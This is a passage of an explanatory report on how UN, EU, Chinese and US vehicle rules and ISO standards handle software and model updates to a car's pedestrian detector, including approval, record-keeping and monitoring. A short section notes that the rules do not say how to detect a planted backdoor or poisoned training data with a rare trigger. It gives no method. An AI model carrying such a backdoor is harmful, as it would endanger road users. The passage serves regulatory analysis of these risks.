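Both regulations belong to a 1958 UN agreement under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Thales' *Driving cybersecurity* counts 54 members, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Members don't have to apply every regulation, and Australia, for example, issues no type approvals. The EU has required cybersecurity approval for all new cars since July 2024.

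The United States is not a member. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles as compliant with federal standards, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, so no authority approves a model before release. NHTSA can act afterwards through investigations and recalls, as it did with Tesla and Waymo. It is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving and opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026. Possible topics include safety monitoring after deployment.

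China has its own mandatory standards. GB 44495-2024 covers vehicle cybersecurity and GB 44496-2024 covers software updates, and both have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026. A third standard, GB 44721:2026, covers automated driving. China published it on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents on vehicle rules.

The newest UN rules also concern automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task, so they would not cover a family car that only has driver assistance. UNECE's vehicle-rules forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two similar texts. Draft Regulation No. 185 is for members of the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of a separate 1998 agreement,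 including the United States and China.

Regulation No. 185 was not yet law in late 2026, although news reports described the rules as adopted. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no direct legal force, because each country decides whether to put it into national law. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

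| Rules | Where they are binding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Members of the 1958 agreement that apply them | In force since January 2021 |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Members that do not object or opt out, once it is adopted | Objection period runs until the end of January 2027 |
| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Only where national law adopts it | Approved in June 2026 |
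| GB 44495 and GB 44496 | China | In force for new types since 1 January 2026 |
| GB 44721 | China | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | EU | In force; latest consolidated version dated 24 March 2026 |

The EU's AI Act has little direct effect on cars. As adopted in 2024, it exempts AI safety components in type-approved vehicles from most of its requirements for high-risk systems, but the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. This could become important because the requirements mention poisoned training data, which Regulation 155 does not.

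### What the voluntary standards add

The regulations mostly describe what a carmaker must achieve, and standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe ways to do it. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's assessors should know. However, its requirements map closely to that standard, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. The page also lists ISO 24089 as the closest match for Regulation 156.

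ISO/SAE 21434, from 2021, sets out a method for analysing risk. For our detector, engineers would list the weights as something to protect and describe the harm if someone altered them. They would then trace the ways an attacker could alter them, rate how feasible each one is, and decide what to do about the risk. ISO 24089, from 2023, covers how to organise updates, from the servers and the update package to the campaign that delivers it to the fleet.

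Unlike those two standards, ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is specifically about learned models, though it deals with safety rather than attackers. It covers how to set safety requirements for an AI component, choose and check its training data, test it, and monitor it in use. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. A carmaker could use ISO/PAS 8800 to justify version 14 to an authority, but would still need type approval.

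### Version 14 brakes later

Suppose version 14 has the same code as version 13 and only the weights are new. It finds more people in dark coats, but it recognises some pedestrians 0.2 seconds later, so at 50 km/h the car travels an extra 2.8 metres before it starts to brake.

| Task | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The carmaker, with evidence from the supplier | Test whether emergency braking still meets Regulation 152; look for effects on other systems |
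| Approve | The authority that granted the braking approval, if the change affects it | Confirm the existing approval, ask for more tests, or extend or refuse approval |
| Record | The carmaker | Save the version, hash, target vehicles and assessment; change the RXSWIN if the authority extends the approval |
| Report | The carmaker | Tell the authority about changes that affect an approval; tell users about the update; include any attacks in the annual cybersecurity report |

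The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, so the supplier that trained the detector cannot take over the carmaker's role. The carmaker has to pass its security requirements on to the supplier, for example in a contract.

The two regulations can lead to different results for the same file. Regulation 155 requires the carmaker to notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity or the documents behind the approval. If version 14 uses the same signing keys and the same computer, it probably doesn't require notification. If the supplier switched to a different public base model, the risks from suppliers would change, and the carmaker might have to notify the authority even if the car braked exactly as before.

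The weak point is the first assessment, in which the carmaker decides whether the later braking affects the approval. If the carmaker wrongly decides that it does not, the authority may not examine the update before release. The authority can inspect the records afterwards, but by then the cars may have been running version 14 for months.

In slides from the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) distinguished type-approval law from the registration law that governs cars after sale, and called on countries to harmonise their rules so that updates affecting a car's approval could reach registered cars. A UN working document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* interprets the amended regulation as requiring an RXSWIN for every approval assessed during an update to registered cars, unless the maker plans no updates for that system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts were still discussing in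 May 2026 how to number approvals for software updates.

In the United States, the carmaker would make the whole assessment itself and could release version 14 without seeking approval. It would still have to recall the cars if the later braking proved to be a safety defect.

### Approving each version or the maker's process

Regulators disagree about how much the requirements for updates and monitoring should depend on the individual model. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed a certified AI management system in October 2026. An authority would check how a carmaker handles training data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars in use. The proposal aims to avoid requiring special AI tests for each product or new approval for model updates.

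If an authority examined every version, a carmaker that releases a new model every month for four vehicle types would need 48 assessments a year. Each assessment could delay a correction while cars kept driving with a known fault. A short official test would also miss most rare faults, so an authority might learn more by checking whether the carmaker tests on enough winter pictures and stops a release when the results are bad.

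The argument for examining each version is that a good process can still produce a bad model. Waymo had monitoring and release procedures in 2025, but a software release still led its cars to pass stopped school buses. A separate UN document, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation, verification and assessment. It covers regulated safety systems in general and does not say that an authority must repeat the full approval each time.

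Japan has raised a related concern about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. It points out that engineers can see little of how such a model decides, and may have trouble reproducing its behaviour or finding the cause of an accident. If the carmaker can't explain why a new version brakes later than the previous one, evidence about its process is less reassuring. Japan wants regulators to identify the problems first and then decide whether these systems need special requirements. It has not proposed that regulators approve every version.

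Process certificates also require countries to trust one another's audits. GlobalAutoRegs reports that several delegations opposed automatically recognizing management-system certificates from other countries. Industry groups, however, worry that a carmaker may need two or three approvals of the same system.

Draft Regulation 185 relies more on safety management, monitoring and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft leaves "system updates and thresholds" for a second phase of work, with draft proposals due by January 2029.

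As a compromise, the carmaker and the authority could agree in advance on which changes need no new approval. They could allow a new detector if it finds at least as many pedestrians as the approved version in every tested condition and never makes the car brake more than 0.1 seconds later. Version 14 would fail the braking rule and need the authority's approval, but most monthly releases would not. The authority would need to keep some of the test scenes secret so that the carmaker couldn't train its models just to pass the tests.

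### What the rules leave open

These rules don't specify how a carmaker should look for a backdoor. Regulation 155's list of threats includes tampering before an update and software designed to enable an attack, so it covers a planted backdoor in general terms. The regulation also requires the carmaker to consider relevant risks that are not on the list, which should include poisoned data. But its countermeasures are secure update procedures, good development practice and testing with "adequate coverage", and it doesn't define what coverage is adequate for a trigger that appears in one picture in ten million.

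The rules on automated driving require companies to monitor their systems and report safety-relevant events, which could include some effects of drift. According to Sidley, however, the global text sets no numerical performance requirements. It therefore does not specify an error rate at which a carmaker would have to restrict or retrain a model.

The European Commission has presented research on indicators that might help with monitoring. Researchers used a collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. Given one crash and one example of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time, and the time left before a collision would do so about 83% of the time. These measures can show that driving has become more dangerous, but regulators would still have to choose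 a limit. They also give little information about failures to detect a pedestrian who happened to be out of the car's way.

Models that keep learning inside the car fit the rules badly. If each car adjusted its own weights, 500,000 cars could soon have 500,000 different models, and no authority would have assessed any of them. The UN document on retraining avoids the problem by stating that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Federated learning can stay within that limit if the cars train only spare copies and the carmaker tests and releases the combined model as a new version, but a car that drove with its own adjusted weights would exceed the limit. The second phase of work on Regulation 185 includes "software parameter adaptation", and the UN's separate group on AI has until June 2027 to submit its formal document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence*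 (2026).

A carmaker may also go out of business before its cars wear out. Under Regulation 155, its duties last as long as any of its cars is on the road, but a bankrupt company can't monitor a fleet or sign a new model. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Germany asked in May 2026 what should happen to vehicle safety in such cases. If nobody takes over the signing keys and the servers, our detector will stay at its last version even as the roads change.
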